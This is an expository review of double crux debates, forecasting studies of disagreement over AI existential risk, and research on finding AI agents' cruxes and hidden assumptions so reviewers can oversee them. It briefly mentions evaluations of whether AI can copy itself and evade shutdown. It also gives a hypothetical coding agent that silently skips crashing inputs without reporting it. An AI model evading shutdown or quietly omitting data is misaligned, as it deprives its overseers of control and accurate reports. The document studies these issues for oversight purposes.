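A critic of the method argued that double cruxes should be rare. On most difficult topics, a careful person's verdict rests on many considerations of moderate weight, and losing one of them changes little. For example, if someone starts at even odds and seven independent considerations each double them, the odds become 128 to 1. Without one of the considerations, they are still 64 to 1, or about 98%. Even if one person has a crux, the other may have a different one or none. Two people may also agree that a consideration supports a verdict and disagree only about how strongly.

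The critic also pointed out that a true crux limits how confident someone can be. If Ana would stop supporting uniforms on learning that they don't reduce bullying, she cannot be more confident that uniforms are a good idea than that they reduce bullying. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure of the recession they name as their crux, must have other reasons. The critic offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would fail this test. The test is a quick way to check for unstated background, because it needs only two numbers from each person.

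As an alternative, the critic described how good philosophers argue. Each offers the considerations that most affect their confidence, without having to find a single belief that decides the matter. They discuss these considerations in order of how likely a change of mind is on each and how much it would matter, and move on when a topic stops being productive.

Defenders at CFAR replied that people find shared cruxes more often than one would expect. In their experience, most people have one or two reasons that matter and add the rest afterwards, rather than carefully weighing a long list. One defender would highly value the method if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it at 10–25%. In some workshop data, about half of participants found one. The defenders conceded that careful reasoners would probably benefit less.

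Another reply was that many considerations can depend on one assumption. Someone may have a dozen good reasons to believe that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared, but they are all irrelevant if that person is on the Moon. Two people can seem to disagree about a dozen pieces of evidence when one is assuming they are on Earth and the other that they are on the Moon, and neither mentions it because it seems obvious. In one example, based loosely on a real conversation, someone accepted every piece of evidence about the harm from global warming but still saw little point in cutting emissions. It turned out that they expected the climate to need large-scale engineering whatever happened to emissions.

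This is a good answer where the background is a tacit premise, but less help with implicit weights, which no shared fact can settle.

The public evidence does not establish how often double crux works. Much of it comes from people who teach the method or who paid to attend a workshop, and Sabien acknowledges that the method has not been formally studied. In one informal comparison, CFAR instructors taught double crux to half of a workshop and general principles of good discussion to the other half. The double crux group resolved disagreements better, but only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and this alone might explain the difference.

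### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

A study of forecasters provides better data, although it did not test CFAR's procedure. In an earlier tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about threats to humanity, especially from AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

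Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The project recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

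Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. In these calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated what each person's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

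The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was growing after the release of GPT-4.

### How the study scored a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much of a crux a question is, rather than only whether it is one. Their first score, the value of information, is how much an answer would reduce one person's uncertainty on average. The uncertainty of a forecast p is its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is zero at 0% or 100% and highest at 50%.

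In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is 0.722 bits now and would average 0.707 bits once she knew the answer, a reduction of about 2%. This is close to the scores of the best questions for the concerned group.

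The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer an answer would bring two people's forecasts. Suppose Alice now puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The growth question is a double crux in numerical form, and it scores 99.3% of the maximum.

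The real questions scored far lower. The table gives each group's median forecasts for four of them and the expected change in the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned / sceptics) | Chance of catastrophe if it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.35% smaller |
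| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.11% smaller |
| The computing power needed for top AI performance falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 1.43% smaller |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 10.33% larger |

The question about evaluators was the strongest shared crux overall. Rosenberg and colleagues call the median pair for this question Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they did not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%.

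To average these outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combined Blake's probability for the event (15%) with Yael's (31.5%) to get 22.17%. They report that the expected gap shrinks by 1.22 points, or 5.35%, to 21.48 points. Directly averaging the two gaps gives a reduction of only about one point. Their figure is probably larger because they scored disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the resulting percentage reduction to the original gap.

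Either way, how much the gap narrows depends on whose estimate of the event is right. By Yael's estimate, the gap would not shrink on average, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. By Blake's, it would shrink by nearly two points, because Yael would probably turn out to have been too worried.

Most of the disagreement would remain after they learned the answer. After the same alarming discovery, Yael would consider catastrophe more than a hundred times as likely as Blake would. In Toulmin's terms, they would be reasoning from the same data with different warrants.

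### What the low scores mean

The results support part of the critic's case. Apart from questions about whether people like themselves would change their minds, the two groups shared none of their five most informative questions for 2030. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually seek power. The median participant in each group considered six of the questions completely uninformative, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year.

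Participants also disagreed about what an answer would mean. Some concerned participants would be more worried if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, since this would suggest faster progress. Others would be reassured that the evaluators were good enough to find them. Ten of the 22 participants said that economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. The two sides would not have discovered this difference if they had stopped talking once they agreed that growth was important.

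But the disagreement may still have had a decisive crux despite the low scores. Most of the questions had to resolve by 2030, while the forecasts ran to 2100. The sceptics' confidence also limited how much they could expect to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance to later raising that estimate to 1%. The researchers also scored each question separately, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement several answers would explain together.

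The forecasts may be unreliable. Researchers asked participants how likely a catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance at 37%. When the researchers asked for an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several then lowered them because of political attention to AI. They apparently gave politics more weight implicitly than they said they did.

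Better questions may exist. In a related project, structured interviews with experts produced questions about AI that eight forecasters found, on average, nine times as informative as popular questions on two forecasting websites. Informativeness here means how much an answer would change one person's view, so the answer to a very informative question can still increase the disagreement between two people.

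### Differences in outlook

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups simply misunderstood each other, and found that each could summarize the other's arguments well. They describe this evidence against misunderstanding as moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarize an argument without grasping why someone finds it convincing.

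The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at most economically important cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the median sceptic 30%. However, the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

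Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the remaining disagreement was about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group thought that a long series of things would have to go right for humanity to survive, reasoning from cases such as the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something more intelligent.

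This is a plausible account of tacit background, but it comes from reading what participants wrote and said. The study did not measure these outlooks or test whether changing one would change a forecast. "Worldview" could also become a name for whatever the questions failed to explain. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why people prefer one way of reasoning, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

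The highest-scoring questions for each group show how such background can stay hidden. For the sceptics, the most informative development by 2030 would be superforecasters becoming more worried. For the concerned group, it would be the safety researchers becoming less worried, which would not change the median sceptic's forecast at all. Participants probably meant that people they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons. Such a crux can predict a change of verdict without anyone stating those reasons.

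Later results have not shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The questions covered other dangers as well as AI, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

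### If one party were an AI system

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI as an assistant in a dispute between scientists. If an AI system were one of the parties, a researcher could test its cruxes directly instead of asking it to predict its own reactions.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent approves its change in 70% of runs. A researcher could tell it in one batch of runs that most of the lost rows came from one hospital, and in another that the losses were spread evenly across hospitals. If approval fell to 10% in the first batch and rose to 95% in the second, the source of the rows would be a crux for the agent, regardless of the reasons it gave. A third batch, with an irrelevant fact added to the prompt, would show whether any addition had a similar effect. Automated crux extraction builds on such comparisons between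 runs.

Repeated runs would also remove some limits of the forecasting study. Its participants had time for 37 questions and never said how they would react to two answers together. An AI system could respond to all 250 ideas and all 31,125 possible pairs of them. Each run could start with no memory of defending a verdict, so the system would have no earlier position to protect. The reviewer would still have limited time and would remember their previous answers.

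A system that can adopt either side's view could help separate the parts of an outlook. Rosenberg and colleagues named four main differences between the groups: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A researcher could give the system the sceptics' position on some of these and the concerned group's on the others. Comparing its forecasts across all 16 combinations would show which differences affected them most.

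These combinations might matter differently to the people the model was imitating. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o often failed to match the human judges it imitated. A model told to argue as a sceptic may also produce the best-known sceptical arguments and omit whatever a particular sceptic leaves unsaid. The reviewer would therefore have to answer the most important combinations personally.

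In double crux, a system that readily takes the reviewer's side may also accept whatever crux the reviewer proposes, so the two can seem to have found the source of their disagreement when they haven't. To guard against this, the researcher could collect the system's verdicts and cruxes in runs that contain nothing from the reviewer, then change the facts behind each crux and check whether the verdict changes.

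## Finding an AI system's cruxes by comparing many runs

A reviewer who wants to know what an AI system's verdict depends on could ask the system. If the answer were reliable, the reviewer could ask before the work began and settle the important questions first. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works. One of its examples, similar to the data-cleaning case, is a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its pipeline and never mentions that it has treated those inputs as unimportant.

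They borrow the word "crux" from double crux but apply it to a single model. They also require that the model's runs disagree about the answer, so nobody can identify a crux from one run. If every run takes the same view of an airline's cash reserves, those reserves are not a crux in this sense, even if the forecast depends heavily on them.

### Three ways to look for cruxes

The verdicts in the study were forecasts, some of them for 59 games in the American college basketball tournament of March 2026. A model with web search wrote three scouting reports on each team, one each in the style of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a tactician. Each run used one report per team, which gave nine combinations and so nine runs per game. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, made the forecasts and did all the work of naming cruxes.

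The other forecasts were about 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. Each event had 29 or 30 runs, and each run did its own web searches.

The method that used the least compute was to ask a model beforehand where the runs would disagree. For the games, the model read all six scouting reports and predicted where analysts with that evidence would disagree. For the events, the larger GPT-5.4 saw only the question, so it could not know what the runs would later find online.

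The next method was to pick one finished run at random and extract the factual premises its forecast relied on. This gave about 12 cruxes per game and six per event.

Comparing runs in pairs took the most compute of any method. A model read two runs and listed the factual questions on which they differed, along with each run's answer. Nine runs make 36 pairs, and 30 runs make 435. The model also compared runs with the same verdict, because their reasons could conflict. For example, one run might pick a team because it predicts few turnovers (losing the ball before shooting), while another predicts many turnovers but picks the same team for its rebounding.

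For the games, the number of distinct cruxes rose from four with two runs to 28 with nine, and it was still rising. Five runs found 61% of those 28.

### Deciding when two cruxes are the same

Models can phrase the same crux in many ways, so Reber and colleagues had to group the paraphrases before they could compare the methods. They used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match in a single step, and instructed it to treat two questions as equivalent if answering one would necessarily answer the other. This took an estimated 86 times less computing than having an ordinary language model judge each pair.

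They pooled 25 cruxes from each of two lists and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They stopped at the number of clusters that stayed the same over the widest range of similarity levels. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists.

Suppose the data-cleaning agent names three cruxes beforehand. Two are about whether the speed-up holds for large files, and the third is about whether the tests cover every date format. Comparing its runs gives three more, all about whether most of the dropped rows came from one hospital. The six cruxes form clusters of two, one and three. No cluster contains cruxes from both lists, so the overlap is 0%.

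That figure means little by itself, because a question with no paraphrase can't share a cluster with another question. Reber and colleagues therefore keep the clusters fixed and reassign the labels "beforehand" and "from runs" at random. In the example, the one-question cluster never has both labels, the two-question cluster has both 60% of the time, and the three-question cluster has both 90% of the time. The average, (0 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3, gives a baseline of 50%. If all six questions had been about different things, the overlap would still have been 0%, but so would the baseline.

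The baseline is the overlap expected if both lists were random samples from the same pool of questions. A score below it means that the lists tend to cover different subjects. Reber and colleagues write that the models do "worse than a random shuffle", but nobody compared the models' questions with random guesses, so the test doesn't show that a model would do better by guessing.

### What the models failed to anticipate

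The cruxes that models named beforehand had little in common with those found by comparing runs. For the games, the overlap was 13.4% against a baseline of 39.2%, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their own baselines. For the events, the overlap was 39.9% against a baseline of 70.9%, and 13 of the 15 events fell below theirs. The overlap and the baseline were both higher for the events, partly because the clusters were much larger. The 50 pooled cruxes formed about five clusters per event and about 20 per game.

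Before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model gave free throws as a possible deciding factor. One crux from the runs was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For Frontier Airlines, GPT-5.4 produced the question of whether the airline would keep enough cash. The cruxes from the runs included the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and a risk score calculated from Frontier's accounts.

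The turnover example also exposes a weakness in the method. The number of turnovers in a past game is a recorded fact, and one of the scouting reports gives it. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that runs can split over a fact that one report states and another leaves out. Such a split may reflect what each run read more than any real uncertainty.

Reading one run came closer to the baseline. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed every crux that came from a pair containing that run, then scored both lower-effort methods against the cruxes that remained. In the table, "coverage" is the share of those cruxes that had a match in the method's list. Each result is followed by its baseline.

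| | Named beforehand | Read off one run |
|---|---|---|
| Games, overlap | 14.6% / 41.4% | 18.8% / 25.1% |
| Games, coverage | 25.7% / 68.4% | 28.6% / 37.8% |
| Events, overlap | 35.1% / 56.9% | 48.5% / 44.0% |
| Events, coverage | 80.3% / 93.7% | 82.9% / 79.6% |

For the games, about 12 cruxes from one run covered slightly more than 25 cruxes named beforehand did, but still missed over 70%. For the events, one run did about as well as a random sample of the same size, but the clusters were so broad that almost any list would have covered most of them. The full lists had many more than 25 cruxes, so someone who read them all would probably find more matches.

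A further check suggests that the number of runs matters more than the pairing. When the researchers extracted cruxes from each of a game's nine runs separately and pooled them, the overlap with the cruxes from pairs was 28.2%, close to the baseline of 30.8%. Reading nine runs costs less than comparing 36 pairs, although the comparisons cost only an estimated six to eight cents per game, not counting the cost of the runs. The advantage of comparing pairs is that it shows which questions the runs disagree about.

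Vague wording may explain part of the gap between overlap and baseline. In the games, 91% of the cruxes from pairs stated a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 32% of those named beforehand. When Reber and colleagues asked for specific values, the model gave them in 97% of its cruxes. The gap shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the model's cruxes were still mostly about other things. For the events, the results varied too much between repeated attempts to show whether asking for specific values helped.

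Three models with public weights also fell below their baselines on the games. The overlap was 38.3% against a baseline of 52.3% for Qwen3 32B, 14.4% against 30.3% for Gemma 4 31B, and 11.5% against 18.6% for gpt-oss-120b. In a separate test with two models, each predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than those of the other model's. A reviewer who asks an agent for its cruxes in advance may therefore learn little more than by asking a different model.

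All these scores depend on the reranker, and there is little evidence that it groups cruxes correctly. Reber and colleagues checked it against another language model's judgments of 2,000 pairs. That model considered 34 of the pairs equivalent, and the clustering put about two-thirds of those together. Only three of the 34 paired a crux named beforehand with one from the runs, which is the kind of match that determines the overlap. If the reranker often misses such matches, the models anticipated more cruxes than the scores suggest. Having people check the pairs would help, particularly those in which one question is general and the other specific.

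### How much a crux matters

Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so missing a decisive one counts the same as missing a trivial one. In 30 of the 59 games, all nine runs picked the same winner. Any disagreements among those runs may have affected their confidence but did not change the pick.

One way to find the important cruxes is to check whether runs on opposite sides of a question reach different verdicts. Suppose the data-cleaning agent approves its change in 14 of 20 runs. It treats the dropped rows as noise in 13 runs and approves in 12 of those. In the other seven it doubts that the rows are noise, and it approves in only two. The question about noise would then be a much better candidate for a crux than a question that splits the runs without affecting approval.

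However, a statement can correlate with a verdict without influencing it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) gives an example from résumé screening. When a model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

To measure such effects, they asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job and generated 500 runs for each version of a résumé. They then restarted the model from each sentence of its written reasoning, grouped similar sentences, and measured how the chance of a "yes" changed after a sentence from each group. Sentences noting that the candidate had held more senior jobs made a "yes" much less likely. Sentences mentioning a skill unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often lowered the chance too. A reviewer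 who regards languages as a harmless bonus might not learn this from a list of the model's reasons.

### Scoring cruxes with a prediction market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) measures the importance of a crux by whether its answer moves a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The benchmark uses 293 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each question, eight models received the same news articles, all published before a chosen date, and each had to name one crux that would have an answer within a window of up to 30 days. Another model then searched later news for the answer and when it became known.

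If p is the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer and p′ is the average in the 24 hours after it, the score in bits is:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The score is zero if the price stays the same, and it grows as the price moves in either direction. A fall from 90% to 50% scores 0.74 bits. A measure based only on the reduction in uncertainty would give −0.53 bits, because the market has become less certain, even though traders have learned something important.

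This score is related to the value of information that Rosenberg and colleagues calculated for their forecasters. Those forecasters estimated how they would react to each answer, whereas a market shows only the reaction to the answer that occurred. If market prices are sound probabilities, the average score over many cruxes still equals the average value of information, but a single score does not show how valuable one crux was.

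Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.016 bits. A crux whose answer arrived at a random time would score 0.007. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also did significantly better than random timing, but the five weaker models did not. Choosing the largest price movement in each window with hindsight would score 0.129, about eight times the best model's result. This upper limit is not a fair target, because some of the largest movements were noise or came from events nobody could have foreseen. Scores rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.90), so newer models may do better.

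The score depends heavily on timing, so two questions that a reviewer would consider almost equally useful can score very differently. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. When they arrested two, the market rose from about 24% to 43%, and the crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had adjusted, and this crux scored 0.002 bits.

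Events that don't happen cause a similar problem. About 64% of the cruxes were answered "no" because the event hadn't happened by the deadline, and traders may have gradually come to expect this. The price would then hardly move at the deadline, even if the question was good. Unrelated news on the same day can also move the price.

Dai et al. and Reber et al. therefore test different abilities. A model could name an event that would move the market without knowing what its own forecast relied on. It could also correctly predict where its runs would disagree, even if no trader cared about the answer. Neither test measures whether a crux explains a disagreement with a particular reviewer.

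### Premises that never vary

Comparing runs lists only the points that vary between them, so it cannot reveal a premise that the model relies on in every run. The reviewer may most need to know about such premises. If the data-cleaning agent treats the dropped rows as noise in all 20 runs, that premise never appears on the list, even though it may be the only point on which the agent and its reviewer disagree.

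One of the Frontier runs that Reber and colleagues reproduce contains a mistake that could easily stay hidden in this way. Around 1 March 2026, the model was forecasting whether Frontier would file for bankruptcy by 1 May, and it counted as evidence that Frontier had not filed by 1 May. All three estimates that the run combined contain this premise, including one that the model wrote from a contrarian viewpoint.

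The mistake also made a large difference. One step of the run started from a probability of 46%, adjusted it for nine pieces of evidence and arrived at 8%. Two of the nine were versions of the impossible fact about May. Without them, the same arithmetic would have given 83%. That would not be a good forecast either, because the run counted the troubles of other airlines several times. Comparing the runs would not have revealed the mistake about May if the other runs had repeated it.

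Macar and colleagues' résumé study had the same limitation. They selected eight prompts on which the model's verdict varied, because their approach "hinges on variability". Their method could not have explained the verdict on a candidate whom the model always rejected.

As models improve, a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that never vary between runs. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models factual questions and looked for wrong answers that kept the same meaning across 15 random samples and the model's default answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but errors that never varied were about as common as in smaller models, or slightly more common.

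A detector that relied on variation from run to run scored 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B's errors in science questions when those errors varied, but 0.46 when they never varied (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model is now old, and a wrong answer to a factual question is not the same as a tacit premise. But comparing runs could also miss a premise that a model learned firmly in training, because that premise might not vary either.

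A reviewer could compare the agent's runs with runs from another family of models, which may not repeat the same errors. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error every time, Llama 3.1 70B did the same only 9.6% of the time. If every run of one model treats the dropped rows as noise and every run of the other rejects that treatment, the reviewer can see the premise. The comparison fails when both models share the premise, which may happen if their training data is similar.

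### Comparing the runs with the reviewer's reasoning

A more direct approach would be to compare the agent's runs with the reviewer's own reasoning. The reviewer would write down a verdict and reasons before seeing any runs, and a model would compare this text with each run. If all 20 runs took one side of a question and the reviewer took the other, that question would be a likely source of their disagreement.

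The existing prompts would need to change. The prompt that Reber and colleagues used for the events sorts claims into those that match, those that contradict each other and those that only one side makes, then builds cruxes from the contradictions. Suppose the reviewer writes that most of the dropped rows came from one hospital, and the agent never mentions hospitals. Because the prompt asks for implicit assumptions, the model might infer that the agent assumed the dropped rows were spread evenly across hospitals. Otherwise, it would leave the reviewer's claim out of the cruxes because only one side made it. Such claims are among the most useful for this purpose, and someone should ask the other side about them.

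The reviewer's text will also leave things out, because a reviewer who only feels that the change looks wrong has little to write down. It might be easier to show the reviewer the premises that appear in every run and ask which seem doubtful. Experts using ripple-down rules do something similar when they pick a difference between two cases instead of stating a general rule. Extracting premises from each run separately would produce the list to show the reviewer, provided the agent had included them in its written reasoning.

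No published study appears to have compared many runs with a reviewer's reasoning in this way, but two experiments have compared a person's view with a single AI opinion. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), Ma, Zheng and colleagues asked people to estimate an applicant's chance of getting into graduate school and to say how much each aspect of the application, such as grades or research, raised or lowered that chance. An AI system discussed with them the points where its own estimates differed, and either side could change its estimates. On difficult cases, people made better decisions and relied on the AI system more appropriately than with conventional explanations. The procedure is well suited to finding differences in implicit weights, but it is less likely to reveal a premise about something that isn't in the application.

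Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead predicted what a typical person would choose. Their system recommended exercises and explained why its choice was better than the predicted one, mentioning only how the two differed. In an experiment with 628 people, participants who saw these explanations improved more at deciding on their own than those who saw explanations of the system's choice alone, and their assisted decisions were no less accurate. Learning and accuracy did not differ significantly when the system contrasted its choice with the participant's actual first choice rather than the predicted one. The experiment did not measure whether anyone found the source of a disagreement.

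No study has yet shown that cruxes extracted from many runs help a person decide, and Reber and colleagues say that showing this would require an experiment with people. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who gave three AI forecasters a crux and its eventual answer. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the forecasters' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. A reviewer would not know the answer in advance and would first have to decide which cruxes were worth investigating.

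## Multiple-choice questions that expose unspoken assumptions

A reviewer can compare their reasons with an agent's only if both have stated them, and people who don't know they disagree see no need to state theirs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a technical lead tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it", and the engineer agrees. The lead means the old version of this machine-learning library, written for the programming language Lua, because the client's code uses it. But the engineer spends the week studying PyTorch, its modern successor.

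Liu and colleagues have a language model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions, which the participants answer separately. Both can easily answer a question about which library the engineer will study, with Lua Torch and PyTorch as options, and their different answers expose the misunderstanding. Asking them whether they still disagreed about anything would not have exposed it. They would have discussed the difference if they had known about it, so both would have said no.

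### How the questions work

Liu and colleagues describe each participant by a public profile r, a private agenda g and tacit assumptions a. The profile is what others can see, such as the person's job and expertise. The agenda contains the person's unstated goals, and the assumptions are premises the person holds without stating them.

Let u be everything that people said aloud in the conversation, and x an issue that it was supposed to settle, such as which library to learn. What participant 1 takes the group to have agreed about x is then

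c₁(x) = C(x; r₁, g₁, a₁, u)

where C stands for whatever leads from a person's background and the conversation to a commitment. The hidden disagreements form the set M of all issues on which two participants' commitments differ:

M = {x : c₁(x) ≠ c₂(x)}

The formula is useful for separating what the model that writes the questions has access to (r and u) from what it has to guess (g and a). It doesn't explain how people reach their commitments, since C could be anything.

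If one person answers A to a multiple-choice question and another answers B, anyone can see that they disagree, so no model has to decide. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. Liu and colleagues count a question only if the answers reflect a real difference in understanding, the participants had not already discussed it, and no earlier question had revealed it.

The wording of the options matters as much as the topic of the question. In one test conversation, two simulated colleagues at an investment firm agree to run an "internal pilot". One means a simulated portfolio, the other an account with real money. GPT-5.4 generated a question about what the pilot should produce first, but one of the options was "a seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy", which fits both meanings. Both colleagues chose it, so the disagreement stayed hidden.

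### Tests with planted disagreements

For the main test, GPT-5.4 invented pairs of participants and wrote 300 work meetings, each with two to four planted disagreements. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions as each participant, with that person's private background in its instructions. GPT-5.4 then judged which differences between their answers counted.

The score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of questions that reveal a planted disagreement, excluding questions that reveal a real but unplanted disagreement. Recall (R) is the share of planted disagreements that the questions reveal. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. In a conversation about software for detecting insider trading, one model asked five questions. Four revealed all four planted disagreements and the fifth was a repeat, so precision was 80%, recall was 100% and F1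 was 89%. If the model had needed 40 questions to find the same four, F1 would have been 18%.

When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the hidden disagreements, its average F1 was 32.2%, compared with 49.5% when they used multiple-choice questions. All nine models they tested improved, by 13.5 points on average. One reason may be that writing a question is easier than stating a disagreement, because the model has to guess where two people differ but not who believes what.

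Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, to write the questions. They first had it imitate good questions from GPT-5.4, then rewarded it for a high F1. Its score rose from 28.0% to 51.8%, which is high for such a small model but not significantly better than GPT-5.4's (p = 0.14).

Missing information seems to limit the scores more than lack of ability. When the models could read both participants' private agendas and assumptions, GPT-5.4 scored 82.0% and even the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 75.8%. Showing them the assumptions is close to giving them the answers, since the planted disagreements came from those assumptions. But the scores suggest that a more capable model reading the transcript alone would still miss many of the disagreements.

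The AI judge is a weak point. Liu and colleagues print two conversations in full, and in both the judge accepted the trained model's question about a planted disagreement but rejected GPT-5.4's question about the same one. Its stated reason for the rejection, that the transcript had already made the disagreement visible, should apply equally to both models' questions. A similar judge had also rewarded the trained model during training, so the model may have learned what such judges accept.

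### Eighteen real meetings

A study of real meetings avoids this problem because the participants did the judging. The 43 people already worked together, mostly on AI research and software, and their 18 meetings lasted 35 minutes on average. Three models each wrote a set of questions from each meeting's transcript. Participants answered all three sets alone, without knowing which model had written each set. They then saw where their answers differed and marked whether each difference was a genuine hidden disagreement.

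The trained model found 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. These figures count a disagreement if at least one participant confirmed it. The trained model's figure falls to 1.89 if a majority must confirm it and to 1.22 if everyone must.

Liu and colleagues defend the looser rule by arguing that sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognize the disagreement. That is plausible, but such a disagreement could also come from a misread question. Even by the strictest count, the trained model found more than one disagreement per meeting and did significantly better than the others.

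Nobody followed up on these disagreements. Some might have derailed a project, while others might have come up in an email the next day anyway. Some questions may also have created differences that didn't exist before. Two colleagues who had never thought about which weeks of data to use would still have had to pick an option, and they might have picked different ones. Asking the same people again a few days later would help distinguish assumptions from guesses.

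### Kinds of hidden disagreement

Liu and colleagues sorted the hidden disagreements into six kinds. The table gives each kind's share of the planted disagreements and of the 116 that participants confirmed in the real meetings. The 116 include some that more than one model found.

| Kind | How the participants differ | Planted | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterial | They share a goal but have different standards for having reached it | 23.3% | 31.9% |
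| Procedural | They agree on what to do but expect different methods or tools | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Definitional | They use the same term with different meanings | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Scopal | They draw the limits of the task differently | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional | One takes for granted something that the other doesn't know or accept | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Referential | They have different instances of the same thing in mind | 15.8% | 2.6% |
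| Other | | 0.2% | 2.6% |

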